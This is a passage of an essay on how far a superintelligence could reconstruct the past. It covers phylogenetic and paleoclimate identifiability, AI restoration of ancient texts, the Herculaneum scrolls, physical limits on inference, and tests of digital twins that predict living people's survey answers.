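Dieselhorst and Stadler found a different way to distinguish between congruent histories. Each line in the tree may have branched many times without leaving any sign in the tree, because one of the two resulting lines died out or is missing from the sample. If $p_0=1-P$ is the probability that a species has no descendants in the tree, the average number of hidden branchings along a line between times $\tau_e$ and $\tau_s$ is

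$$\int_{\tau_e}^{\tau_s}2\lambda\,p_0\,d\tau$$

The factor of 2 is there because either of the two new lines could be the one that leaves no descendants.

Congruent histories have the same $\lambda_p$, and $\lambda p_0=\lambda-\lambda_p$, so their numbers of hidden branchings differ whenever their speciation rates do. For the three histories in the table, a line running from 20 million years ago to the present has an average of 0, 4.3 and 9.4 hidden branchings, respectively. Dieselhorst and Stadler prove that the tree and the numbers of hidden branchings together identify $\lambda$, $\mu$ and even $\rho$.

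Nobody can count hidden branchings directly, but DNA may contain evidence of them. Suppose mutations occur in bursts, with an average of two each time a species branches. In the history with constant rates, the line just described has an average of 5.3 bursts, including the one at its beginning, or about 10.7 mutations. A line without hidden branchings could have the same average if its single burst produced an average of about 10.7 mutations.

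The two cases differ in how much the number of mutations varies from line to line. If the number of mutations in each burst follows a Poisson distribution, the variance is 10.7 with a single burst but about 28 with hidden branchings, because the number of bursts varies too. Two candidate answers fit both the average and the variance, but the skewness of the distribution distinguishes them. Dieselhorst and Stadler prove that this works for two standard models of bursts, and that the size of the bursts and the rates of speciation and extinction can then be determined from the DNA.

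The result depends on mutations occurring at branchings. This is a natural assumption for cells, which copy their DNA each time they divide. It is more doubtful for species, although the theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that most evolutionary change happens when species split. If mutations accumulate only with time, the DNA contains no information about hidden branchings, and the ambiguity remains.

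When Louca and Pennell published their theorem, Louca told UBC Science that biologists had lacked a good understanding of what information in these trees was "forever lost" (*Research challenges traditional methods used to analyze trees of life*). But the DNA that biologists used to infer a tree may still contain information that the tree lacks, so a superintelligence that analysed the sequences directly could learn things that no analysis of the tree would reveal.

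A single fossil species that left no living descendants would rule out the first history in the table. Distinguishing the other two is harder, because nobody knows in advance what fraction of extinct species have been found as fossils. If palaeontologists have found 150 extinct species, those could be 10% of 1,500 or 3.4% of 4,400. Rannala and Yang mention a recent study that concludes that a birth–death model with fossils is nevertheless identifiable. Louca and Pennell note that if $\mu$ and $\rho$ are known from any other source, only one history in the congruence class remains.

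### Why DNA alone cannot date a branching

So far the investigator has known the exact date of every branching, but DNA alone cannot supply these dates. The number of differences between two species depends on the mutation rate multiplied by the time since they separated. Doubling the rate and halving the age of every branching in a tree gives the same distribution of DNA sequences. Biologists therefore need other evidence to set the timescale, usually a fossil of known age.

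Even the relative lengths of branches can be ambiguous, because some positions in the genome change faster than others. Suppose each position has two possible states, and two species match at 80% of positions. If all positions change equally fast, the two species are separated by an average of 0.26 changes per position. If half the positions never change and the rest change twice as fast, the average is 0.40. The average mutation rate is the same in both cases, so the species would have separated 58% longer ago in the second.

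Comparing more species adds constraints, but Evans and Warnow prove in *Unidentifiable divergence times in rates-across-sites models* that the ambiguity can remain. They consider three species, with a known ancestral state at each position and only one unknown branch length. They show that two different values of that length, each with its own distribution of mutation rates across positions, can predict exactly the same data, so even infinitely many positions would not be enough to choose between them.

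Biologists usually assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution, which is convenient to calculate with. The branch length is identifiable under this assumption. But Evans and Warnow show that distributions arbitrarily close to a gamma distribution, and just as smooth, can produce the ambiguity. They know of no biological argument that the rates follow a gamma distribution exactly.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Evans and Warnow's construction only produces pairs of branch lengths that are close together, and they leave open whether lengths that are far apart could also be indistinguishable. They also show that if the distribution of rates were known, the data would determine the branch length.

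### Temperature and ice in sea shells

Climate scientists have a similar problem with the shells of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures whose remains accumulate on the ocean floor. A shell's δ¹⁸O depends on both the temperature and the δ¹⁸O of the water in which it formed. Shells take up more oxygen-18 in colder water. In 1953 Samuel Epstein and colleagues published a calibration, based on mollusc shells, in which δ¹⁸O falls by about 0.23‰ for each degree of warming.

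The water changes because polar snow is low in oxygen-18, so the sea becomes richer in it when ice sheets grow. During the last ice age, the ice sheets held enough water to lower the sea level by about 125 metres. In 2002, Daniel Schrag and colleagues used old seawater trapped in mud on the ocean floor to estimate that the ocean's δ¹⁸O was about 1.0‰ higher during the ice age than today, or 0.008‰ for each metre the sea level fell.

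If $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature in degrees and $I$ is the extra ice in metres of sea level, the change in a shell's δ¹⁸O is therefore approximately

$$\Delta\delta=-0.23\,\Delta T+0.008\,I$$

Suppose shells from an ice age have a δ¹⁸O 1.5‰ higher than modern shells from the same place. Each of the following climates would produce this difference.

| Cooling | Fall in sea level from extra ice |
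|---|---|
| 6.5 °C | 0 m |
| 4 °C | 73 m |
| 2 °C | 130 m |
| 0 °C | 188 m |

Measuring a million more of these shells would determine the 1.5‰ very precisely but would not help choose between the rows. Only the combination of temperature and ice is identifiable, as $\lambda_p$ is for the tree. Measuring oxygen-17, a third form of oxygen, would hardly help either. Its changes are about half as large as those in oxygen-18 whether temperature or ice causes them, so it gives nearly the same equation.

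The ambiguity led to a disagreement. In 1955 Cesare Emiliani argued that temperature caused most of the change in ice-age shells. In 1967 Nicholas Shackleton argued that ice caused most of it, because deep-sea shells had changed about as much as surface shells. Deep water is so cold that it could have cooled by only about 4 °C before freezing. That much cooling would explain at most about 1‰ of the roughly 1.7‰ change since the last ice age, so ice must account for the rest. The freezing point of seawater rules out some possible climates but leaves more than one that fits the data.

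The magnesium in the shells provides a second equation. Foraminifera build more magnesium into their shells in warmer water. In 2003 Pallavi Anand and colleagues compared shells caught in the Sargasso Sea with the temperatures in which they had grown, and found that the ratio of magnesium to calcium rises by about 9% per degree. This ratio does not depend directly on how much ice there is:

$$\Delta\ln(\text{Mg/Ca})=0.09\,\Delta T$$

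If the shells in the example have a ratio 20% lower than modern ones, the water was about 2.5 °C colder, since $\ln(0.8)/0.09 \approx -2.5$. Cooling then accounts for 0.57‰ of the change in δ¹⁸O. The remaining 0.93‰ corresponds to about 116 metres of sea-level change.

The answer depends on the accuracy of the second measurement, because an error of 1 °C in the temperature inferred from magnesium changes the inferred sea level by 29 metres. The magnesium in shells also depends on conditions other than temperature. Saltier water raises the ratio, and shells that partly dissolve on the sea floor lose magnesium. The amount of magnesium in seawater has also changed over tens of millions of years. Local rainfall and evaporation affect the δ¹⁸O of surface water, so the 0.93‰ may not all be due to ice.

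The old seawater in the mud provides a check for the last ice age, because its δ¹⁸O doesn't depend on temperature. Diffusion has blurred this record, as it has in ice cores, so scientists have to model the blurring to estimate the original value. If the shells in the example date from that time, subtracting the ocean-wide change of 1.0‰ leaves 0.5‰, which corresponds to about 2.2 °C of cooling. This is close to the 2.5 °C estimated from magnesium, and the two estimates have different sources of error.

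## What greater intelligence can add

The fourth premise of the argument for recovering the past is that a capable enough intelligence can do the computation. A superintelligence would meet this premise more easily than the other three, and some writers think people greatly underestimate how much it could work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known statement of this view. In it, stars begin to flicker, sending the Earth one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which seem to form a picture of a universe with different physics. They have ten years to study it before the next picture arrives. By the fifth picture, their theory predicts almost exactly what they will see.

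Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

He accepts the limits that information theory sets. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and it gives no information about anything it doesn't correlate with. But he argues that humans come nowhere near these limits.

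### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argues that the frames contain almost no evidence for either theory of gravity. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few images, such as that the world has three dimensions and that apples speed up as they fall. But it would learn less from each further frame, and none shows that masses attract each other.

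In Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them with billions of times more force. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls and a very sensitive balance shielded from draughts.

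The frames also fit simpler theories, such as that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Over a fall of one metre, the apple's positions under constant acceleration and under Newton's theory differ by at most about 50 nanometres, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The positions under Newton's theory and general relativity differ by less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The evidence that favoured Einstein came from astronomy, where observers measured a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and found that starlight bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun.

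titotal had illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer-generated. The software behind them used neither theory of gravity.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim replied that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind already familiar with curved geometry. They also argued that the laws of physics may take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. The amount of data matters little, though, if the theories in question predict the same pixels. Another reply was that the apple is itself evidence, because the chemistry of living things may be impossible in a purely Newtonian world. If the superintelligence can rule out that someone drew the apple, this is a reasonable argument for quantum physics, but a much weaker one for any particular theory of gravity.

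Suppose general relativity takes ten more bits to specify than constant acceleration, and the superintelligence halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit. The odds against general relativity then start at 1,024 to 1. Since both theories predict the same frames, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many frames the superintelligence sees. If the defenders are right that general relativity is the simpler theory, the superintelligence would have favoured it before seeing any frames of the falling apple.

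Yudkowsky's literal claim, that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, is plausible. As he points out, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. Thinking of a hypothesis is valuable because people can't test it until someone has thought of it, and someone who had thought of general relativity would know to look at Mercury's orbit. But thinking of a hypothesis is different from having evidence that favours it. A superintelligence might likewise think of the true explanation of a past event immediately and still be unable to tell it from the alternatives.

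### Where intelligence does help

Some answers already follow from the available data and are only hard to compute. In public-key cryptography, the public key contains enough information to work out a matching secret key, and the secret is safe only because doing so takes too much computation. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

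The model needed no new data about anyone's key, because the weakness was already in the published design. A superintelligence might similarly read historical ciphers that no one has yet deciphered. But the work of attacking HAWK still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger keys remain impractical to break. No mathematical discovery could reveal the ten die rolls that a writer disguised with secret random numbers.

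A superintelligence could also notice traces that others overlook, as biologists did when they looked for signs of hidden branchings in DNA. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Their ink is also mostly carbon, so it hardly stands out from the papyrus in X-rays. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the slight relief that ink leaves on the surface.

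Several weak traces can be informative together. If two methods of dating a manuscript have independent, normally distributed errors of typical size $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best combined estimate has an error $\sigma$ given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

Combining two independent date estimates with errors of 60 and 40 years gives an estimate with an error of 33 years. *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* introduced Enoch in 2025, a program that estimates dates from handwriting and gives a probability for each possible date. Its developers applied it to 135 of the roughly 1,000 Dead Sea Scrolls. But Enoch learned to date handwriting from scrolls with radiocarbon dates, so a systematic error in those dates would carry over to its estimates. Its estimates are therefore not fully independent of radiocarbon,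 and the formula for combining independent errors would make a combination of the two look too precise.

Finally, a superintelligence could choose better what to measure next. Before making a measurement, an investigator can calculate how many bits of information it should yield on average. Another billion sums of the red and blue dice should yield zero bits, but enough separate throws of the red die should yield nearly one. The same calculation shows how much information a more precise instrument should gain from an ice core.

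*Pliny the Younger advances geochronology* (2026) is an example of what well-chosen measurements can do. Geologists date volcanic rock by the argon that radioactive potassium produces in it, but rock from the 79 CE eruption of Vesuvius contains very little of this argon. The researchers improved their instruments and experimental design, and made the best measurement yet of a correction for an interfering isotope. They dated the eruption ten times more precisely than anyone had without historical records.

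### Restoring damaged texts

Researchers can use AI systems that restore ancient texts to measure what better inference adds. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Aeneas, a model trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. From a damaged text, and in some cases a photograph, it suggests the missing letters, a date and a place of origin, and it finds similar inscriptions. For gaps of up to ten characters, its top 20 suggestions include the correct text 73% of the time when the length of the gap is known, and 58% when it isn't. It identifies the correct Roman province, out of 62, for 72% of inscriptions, and its dates fall within about 13 years of the ranges that historians give.

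Twenty-three historians tried to restore, date and place 60 inscriptions with and without the help of Aeneas, a neural network introduced in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*. ZME Science reports that they got 39% of the missing characters wrong when working alone, compared with 21% when they could see Aeneas's predictions. According to the paper, historians using Aeneas restored and placed texts better than either historians or Aeneas alone.

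Such systems do best where a text is predictable. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) reports that Aeneas had a character error rate of 39% in the formulaic parts of documents and 72% in the main text. A reader can complete a stock phrase as easily as the missing letter in "libr–ry", but the main text contains details particular to that document, which other documents can't supply.

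In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 600 million words of Greek, dating from antiquity to 1900. They cut gaps of up to 25 characters into the texts and trained the model to fill them. Then they tested it on documents they had withheld from training.

About 69% of the gaps in McGovern and colleagues' test data were only one to three characters long, and experts usually fill such gaps without help. Ordinary averages therefore overstate how well restoration systems handle difficult gaps. In the results below, McGovern and colleagues gave every gap length from 1 to 20 characters equal weight. All systems were given the length of each gap.

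| Type of text | Apollo Restore: best guess correct | Apollo Restore: correct text in top 20 | Best earlier system: best guess correct | Best earlier system: correct text in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday documents on papyrus | 43% | 63% | 16% | 27% |
| Literature on papyrus | 18% | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Stone inscriptions | 25% | 39% | 18% | 24% |

Wording recurs across receipts and contracts far more than across philosophical works, which probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Knowing the length of the gap also helps. Without it, Apollo Restore's best guess for everyday documents was right 33% of the time instead of 43%.

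McGovern and colleagues also tested general-purpose AI models on 200 gaps in everyday documents. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 15% right, compared with 45% for Apollo Restore. Stronger general models have appeared since, but the result suggests that general ability was a poor substitute for specialised training on Greek texts.

*Stoicheia* (2026) measures the value of that kind of knowledge directly. This system had a character error rate of 16% on Greek inscriptions and 10% on papyri. When its developers skipped the initial training on other Greek texts in an earlier version, the error rates rose by 5.6 and 3.4 percentage points. (The gaps differ from those in the Apollo Restore tests, so the two systems are not directly comparable.)

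AI can also help experts find answers they would otherwise miss. The issuer's name is missing from a tax receipt of 65 CE, but the signature shows that it was Germanos. Only one of the four scholars who worked on the receipt unaided restored the name, while both who used Apollo Restore did.

### New measurements and better inference

The Herculaneum scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so researchers scan them with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet inside the scan and flatten it on a computer. In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, used machine learning to read several columns of the scroll PHerc. Paris 4. They worked from an existing scan with a resolution of 7.91 micrometres.

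In June 2026, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues reported the first reading of an entire sealed scroll, PHerc. 1667, in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*. The scroll contains about 22 columns of a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. To read it, they needed new scans with a resolution of 2.4 micrometres as well as better software.

Researchers also rescanned PHerc. Paris 4 at the new resolution, which made its ink directly visible in the X-ray data. The ink matched the 2023 reading, confirming that machine learning had recovered real text from the older scan.

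| Result | New measurements | Better inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | None | All of the gain |
| Aeneas and Apollo Restore | None | All of the gain |
| 2023 reading of PHerc. Paris 4 | None | Ink detection by machine learning |
| 2026 reading of PHerc. 1667 | Sharper scans | Better unrolling and ink detection |
| 2026 check of PHerc. Paris 4 | Sharper scan | Little needed, since the ink was visible |
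| Argon date for the eruption | Better instruments and a better correction | Better experimental design |

Hundreds of scrolls are still sealed. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*, the team has unwrapped about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris 4. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as making the process work automatically and reliably for every scroll. A superintelligence could presumably do this, and most of the text it recovered would be information that has survived for 2,000 years.

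It could not do the same for the rest of PHerc. 1667. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) reports that people tried to open the scroll by hand in the 19th century, in 1969 and in the 1980s, and destroyed its outer layers. The surviving core is about 8 centimetres high, while the original scroll was 19 to 24. Smithsonian Magazine reports that these attempts destroyed more than half of the scroll's contents. No scan can recover the missing columns unless another copy turns up.

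### Convincing inventions and how to detect them

The models that detect ink in the scrolls have never learned letters or words. They mark signs of ink and papyrologists do the reading, so the models can't fill a hole with likely Greek. Apollo Restore does fill holes with likely Greek, because its training gave it a strong prior about what Greek texts contain.

A damaged sentence in PHerc. 1667 shows the risk of a plausible but wrong restoration. Apollo Restore's first suggestion was "we are by nature diverse". This is good Greek, and the word for "diverse" and its relatives occur in 28 Herculaneum papyri. McGovern and colleagues then changed one letter earlier in the sentence to an alternative the editors had noted. The first suggestion became "to do as is in our nature", which the editors had also proposed. Images of the papyrus support the altered letter, so the sentence about diversity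 was probably never in the scroll.

Experts can't reliably detect such inventions by judging how convincing they are. In a blind test on everyday documents, scholars compared Apollo Restore's suggestions with the editors' where the two disagreed, and rated Apollo Restore's at least as good in 37% of cases. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure plausibility, not correctness, since nobody knows what the lost text was.

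A more reliable test is to hide surviving text and see whether the system can restore it. This also shows whether the system's confidence is justified. A calibrated system is right 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%, and likewise for every other probability. Out of 100 answers given a probability of 80%, about 80 should be right, give or take 4. If only 60 are right, the system is badly overconfident.

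Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 95% of tax receipts end with the same formula, and a system gives that formula a probability of 95% for every torn receipt. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has learned nothing about which receipts were the exceptions, and those may interest a historian most. A better measure is the average, over many hidden answers, of

$$\log_2\frac{\text{probability the system gave the true answer}}{\text{how common that answer is in general}}$$

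This is the number of bits the system gains from the surviving text. For the receipts it is zero. A system that gave the formula a 99.9% probability would score about −0.21 bits, because its few errors would lower its score more than its confidence about the rest would raise it. No system, including a superintelligence, can on average score higher than the mutual information between the surviving and missing text.

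When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a good system should spread its probability over several answers. Google DeepMind used its Aeneas model to date the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. The model's probabilities had a small peak between 10 and 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE, matching the two dates historians have argued for. Because Aeneas learned to date inscriptions from historians' work on other ones, its answer is not independent evidence about who is right.

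A test on hidden text is only fair if the system has not seen the answer elsewhere. McGovern and colleagues removed from their test every inscription that shared 25 consecutive characters with the inscriptions used in training, which left 1,482. The hidden parts should also resemble the real gaps. Documents often break at the edges, and a system that performs well on gaps in the middle of a line may do much worse on a missing corner.

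The same kind of test works beyond texts. The geologists who dated the eruption of Vesuvius could check their result against the historical date, which comes from more than one record. Pliny the Younger, who saw the eruption, gave the day in a letter, and the earliest surviving source for the year is the later historian Cassius Dio. But such tests need a record to check against, so they can't show whether a reconstruction is accurate for kinds of events that nobody ever recorded.

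### Limits on a reasoner inside the universe

Laplace imagined an intelligence that observes the universe from outside, but a real superintelligence would be part of the universe it studies. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that being part of the universe is enough to make some facts impossible for it to infer, whatever the laws of physics and however much computing power it has.

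Wolpert describes observation, prediction and memory in the same way: a reasoner considers a yes-or-no question about the universe and gives an answer. Let $u$ be a complete history of the universe, $X(u)$ the way the reasoner is set up in that history, and $Y(u)$ its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The reasoner can infer a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is some setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

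$$X(u)=x\quad\text{implies}\quad Y(u)=1\ \text{exactly when}\ \Gamma(u)=\gamma$$

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a short proof that for every reasoner there is some quantity $\Gamma$ it cannot infer. Let $\Gamma$ be the reasoner's own answer, $Y$. To infer $\Gamma$, the reasoner must be able to answer "Is your answer to this question no?", but both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Adding a second reasoner to answer such questions doesn't help, because the two together form a larger reasoner, which also has a question it cannot answer.

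Wolpert also proves that two reasoners can't each infer the other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. For example, if Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no, they can't both be right. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ.

The theorem also applies to the past. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a million years ago determined what the reasoner will answer today. If someone asks whether that state was one that leads to the answer "no", the reasoner can't answer correctly. But this is a very contrived fact. The theorem doesn't prevent a superintelligence from inferring what a burnt letter said. Another reasoner, or the same one an hour later, could also easily report what the original answer had been. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No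 Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes Aaronson as saying that this kind of limit "always seemed pretty obvious", although he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

Physical limits on computation matter more for ambitious reconstructions. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy $E$ can pass through at most $4E/h$ distinguishable states per second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. For one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, this is about $5\times10^{50}$ steps per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth could take at most about $10^{93}$ steps in ten billion years. If it checked one possible past per step, it could search all combinations of about 309 unknown bits. A quantum computer could handle about twice as many bits, but a one-page letter contains a few thousand.

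A superintelligence therefore can't rely on trying every possibility. It needs shortcuts, like the attack on HAWK, and some problems may not have any that are fast enough. Shortcuts often exist for the problems historians care about, because language and human behaviour have a lot of structure.

Memory is also limited. To calculate the whole planet's past from its exact present state, a superintelligence would need a complete description of that state. By Bennett's figures, the vibrations of the Earth's atoms have about $10^{51}$ bits of entropy, so describing them completely would take about that many bits. At one bit per atom, the memory would need roughly ten times as many atoms as the Earth has. Erasing it once at room temperature would release at least as much heat as the Sun gives off in two hours. The superintelligence would also have to fill the memory without disturbing anything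 it had not yet measured.

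## Reconstructing the mind of a dead person

To bring back one dead person, a superintelligence would need to know the state of a single brain, or enough of it to create a mind with the same memories and character, rather than the past of the whole planet. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, assumes that it would be, provided it could not tell from its own experience that it was a copy. Most of the proposals need a similar assumption. Even if the assumption is right, the superintelligence would still have to find out what the person's brain was like.

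### What the proposals start from

In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Moravec listed the sources for reconstructing a dead person: the person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of people who knew them. Where these left gaps, he expected future archaeologists to have "wonder-instruments" that could measure deeply buried objects atom by atom.

Jacob Cannell and Turchin would reconstruct everyone at once. In *Resurrection through simulation*, Cannell proposes simulating a stretch of history and forcing the simulation to match all the surviving evidence. He expects most of that evidence to come from scanned brains and the internet. Turchin would add DNA from graves, old furniture, paper and soil. He argues that simulating all of humanity makes better use of each trace, because one trace can tell us about many people. If a town had a tower, for example, everyone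 who lived there knew about it.

Other proposals rely on people preparing before they die. In "digital immortality", a person records as much of their life as possible, and a later AI adjusts a general model of the human mind until it fits the recordings. People can also arrange to have their brains preserved.

Frank Tipler and the writer Paul Almond proposed ways to reconstruct a dead person without evidence about them. Tipler expected a superintelligence at the end of the universe to simulate all possible humans. Almond imagined a technician who has lost someone's brain scan and fills an empty file with random bits from a quantum device.

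| Proposal | Starting material | What fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's archaeologists | Surviving traces of the person | Knowledge of history and human nature |
| Cannell's and Turchin's simulations | Surviving traces of everyone | Simulated events that fit the evidence |
| Digital immortality | Recordings made during life | A general model of the human mind |
| Tipler's simulation | Nothing about the person | Every possibility |
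| Almond's random file | Nothing about the person | Chance |
| Brain preservation | The brain itself | Knowledge of how brains work |

### Counting the bits

Suppose someone left ten million words of writing, about eleven times as much as Shakespeare did. Much of English is predictable, so it carries somewhat less than ten bits per word, and the text contains at most about $10^8$ bits.

Brains probably store most long-term memories in synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's brain and estimated that each could have one of about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits. At that rate, the roughly $1.5\times10^{14}$ synapses in the outer layer of the human brain would hold about $7\times10^{14}$ bits. Moravec had earlier guessed that fewer than $10^{15}$ bits would be enough to describe a brain.

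| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name and two dates on a gravestone | about 50 |
| How one person's DNA differs from a standard human genome | $10^7$ to $10^8$ |
| Ten million words of text | $10^8$ |
| Everything a person does in 80 years | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| Strengths of the synapses | $7\times10^{14}$ |
| Continuous video for 80 years | $10^{16}$ |

The text contains one bit for every seven million bits in the synapses. DNA adds little, and nothing about what happened to the person. Identical twins have almost the same DNA but different memories.

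A lifetime of video contains more bits than the synapses do, but most of those bits describe wallpaper, traffic and other people. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about ten bits per second. The figure for everything a person does in 80 years is based on that rate. The video would also show much of what the person saw and heard, which helped to form their memories, but not what they noticed or thought about it.

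Defenders of reconstruction can reply that most of a brain's structure is common to all people. A superintelligence that understood brains could fill in the common part, as a reader of English fills in the missing letter of "libr–ry", and would need traces only to work out what made this person different. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on how quickly people learn and forget, that an adult's long-term memory holds only about $10^9$ bits. Ten million words would then amount to a tenth of what the person had learned.

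This is a good reply, so the comparison with synapses can't settle the matter by itself. A brain may use many synapses to store one fact, and much of what it stores may be things that everyone in that person's time and place knew. But counting the bits in a text doesn't establish that they are the right ones, since a hundred million bits about the weather would leave most of the writer's memories undetermined. And nearly all of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived left no writing.

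### Memories that affected nothing else

Suppose a woman out walking alone in 1890 saw a fox cross the path. She never mentioned it or wrote it down, and it changed nothing she did later, but she remembered it all her life. (The memory did slightly affect the heat that her brain gave off, but that heat has long since left the Earth.)

Let $M$ be this memory, $B$ everything else about her mind, and $T$ all the traces that anyone could still collect. The traces depend on the memory only through its connection with the rest of her, so by the data processing inequality

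$$I(M;T)\le I(M;B)$$

An investigator who has only the traces a dead woman left can do no better, on average, at guessing whether she saw a fox on a particular day than someone who knew every other fact about her mind. The investigator might know that she often walked in woods where foxes lived, but could not tell a woman who saw a fox that day from an otherwise identical woman who saw a hare, because both would have left the same traces.

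Suppose a superintelligence reconstructs a dead woman's mind, and each of her private memories contains ten bits of information that nothing else determines. A guess at one of these memories has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so if the superintelligence gave her 10,000 plausible private memories, about ten would be right. Nobody could tell which ten, not even the reconstructed woman, because she would remember all 10,000 equally vividly.

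Understanding what human brains have in common doesn't help here, because this memory is part of what made her different. Another reply is that the reconstruction need only behave as she did. To do so in every possible situation, it would have to answer correctly when asked what she saw on her walk. A reconstruction might match her behavior in every situation that other people witnessed, but many different minds would match it too. Turchin calls this "immortality-for-others" and considers it very weak, because other people remember so little.

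The New Atlantis goes further and overstates the case by arguing that the surviving evidence leaves out everything internal. Its examples are a cinema ticket, which doesn't show what someone thought of the film, and emails, which it says contain only what the writer wanted others to read. But people's feelings affect what they write, sometimes against their intentions, so their letters do contain information about their inner lives. Researchers can measure how much by studying people who are still alive.

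### Tests on living people

A language model that imitates a particular living person is often called a digital twin. Researchers can test the twin by asking it and the person the same question and comparing the answers. They test systems that restore damaged texts in a similar way, by hiding words that survive and checking whether the system recovers them.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 American adults and interviewed each for about two hours. In the latest version of the study, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The participants answered these questions twice, two weeks apart.

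| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude was given the interview and surveys, but not the person's answers to the questions it had to predict. It closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. A predictor could score higher than the person's own consistency. Suppose every question has two answers, and each person gives their usual one 88% of the time. If asked twice, they would give the same answer on 79% of questions, because they can slip on either occasion. Someone who knew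 all their usual answers would be right 88% of the time.

The same simulations failed to predict how people shared money in games with real stakes. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices changed by 0.21 between the two occasions.

High accuracy can also come mostly from knowing what people in general would say. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers from about 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each, and reported that digital twins based on this data predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people with their twins in 19 new studies. The twins' answers averaged 74.8% on a measure of closeness to the people's answers, compared with 73.4% for the same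 model given no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20.

That could mean that people answer partly at random or that the twins miss something real. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two possibilities with questions that people in the *Twin-2K-500* dataset had answered twice. They looked at how far each person's answer was from the average answer to the same question. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable, and the rest was noise. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, an explained share $R^2$ corresponds to

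$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-R^2)$$

bits of information per answer.

| Predictor | Variation explained | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that knows the person's other answers | 5.3% | 0.04 |
| Statistical formula fitted to other people's answers | 15.4% | 0.12 |
| Perfect knowledge of everything stable | 61.2% | 0.68 |

The formula used the same information about each person as the language model, but it could also learn from other people how that information relates to each question. The twins' data therefore contained at least three times as much information as the language model extracted. A superintelligence would also do better than the language model, but Ahn and colleagues can't say how much of the remaining signal is in the data.

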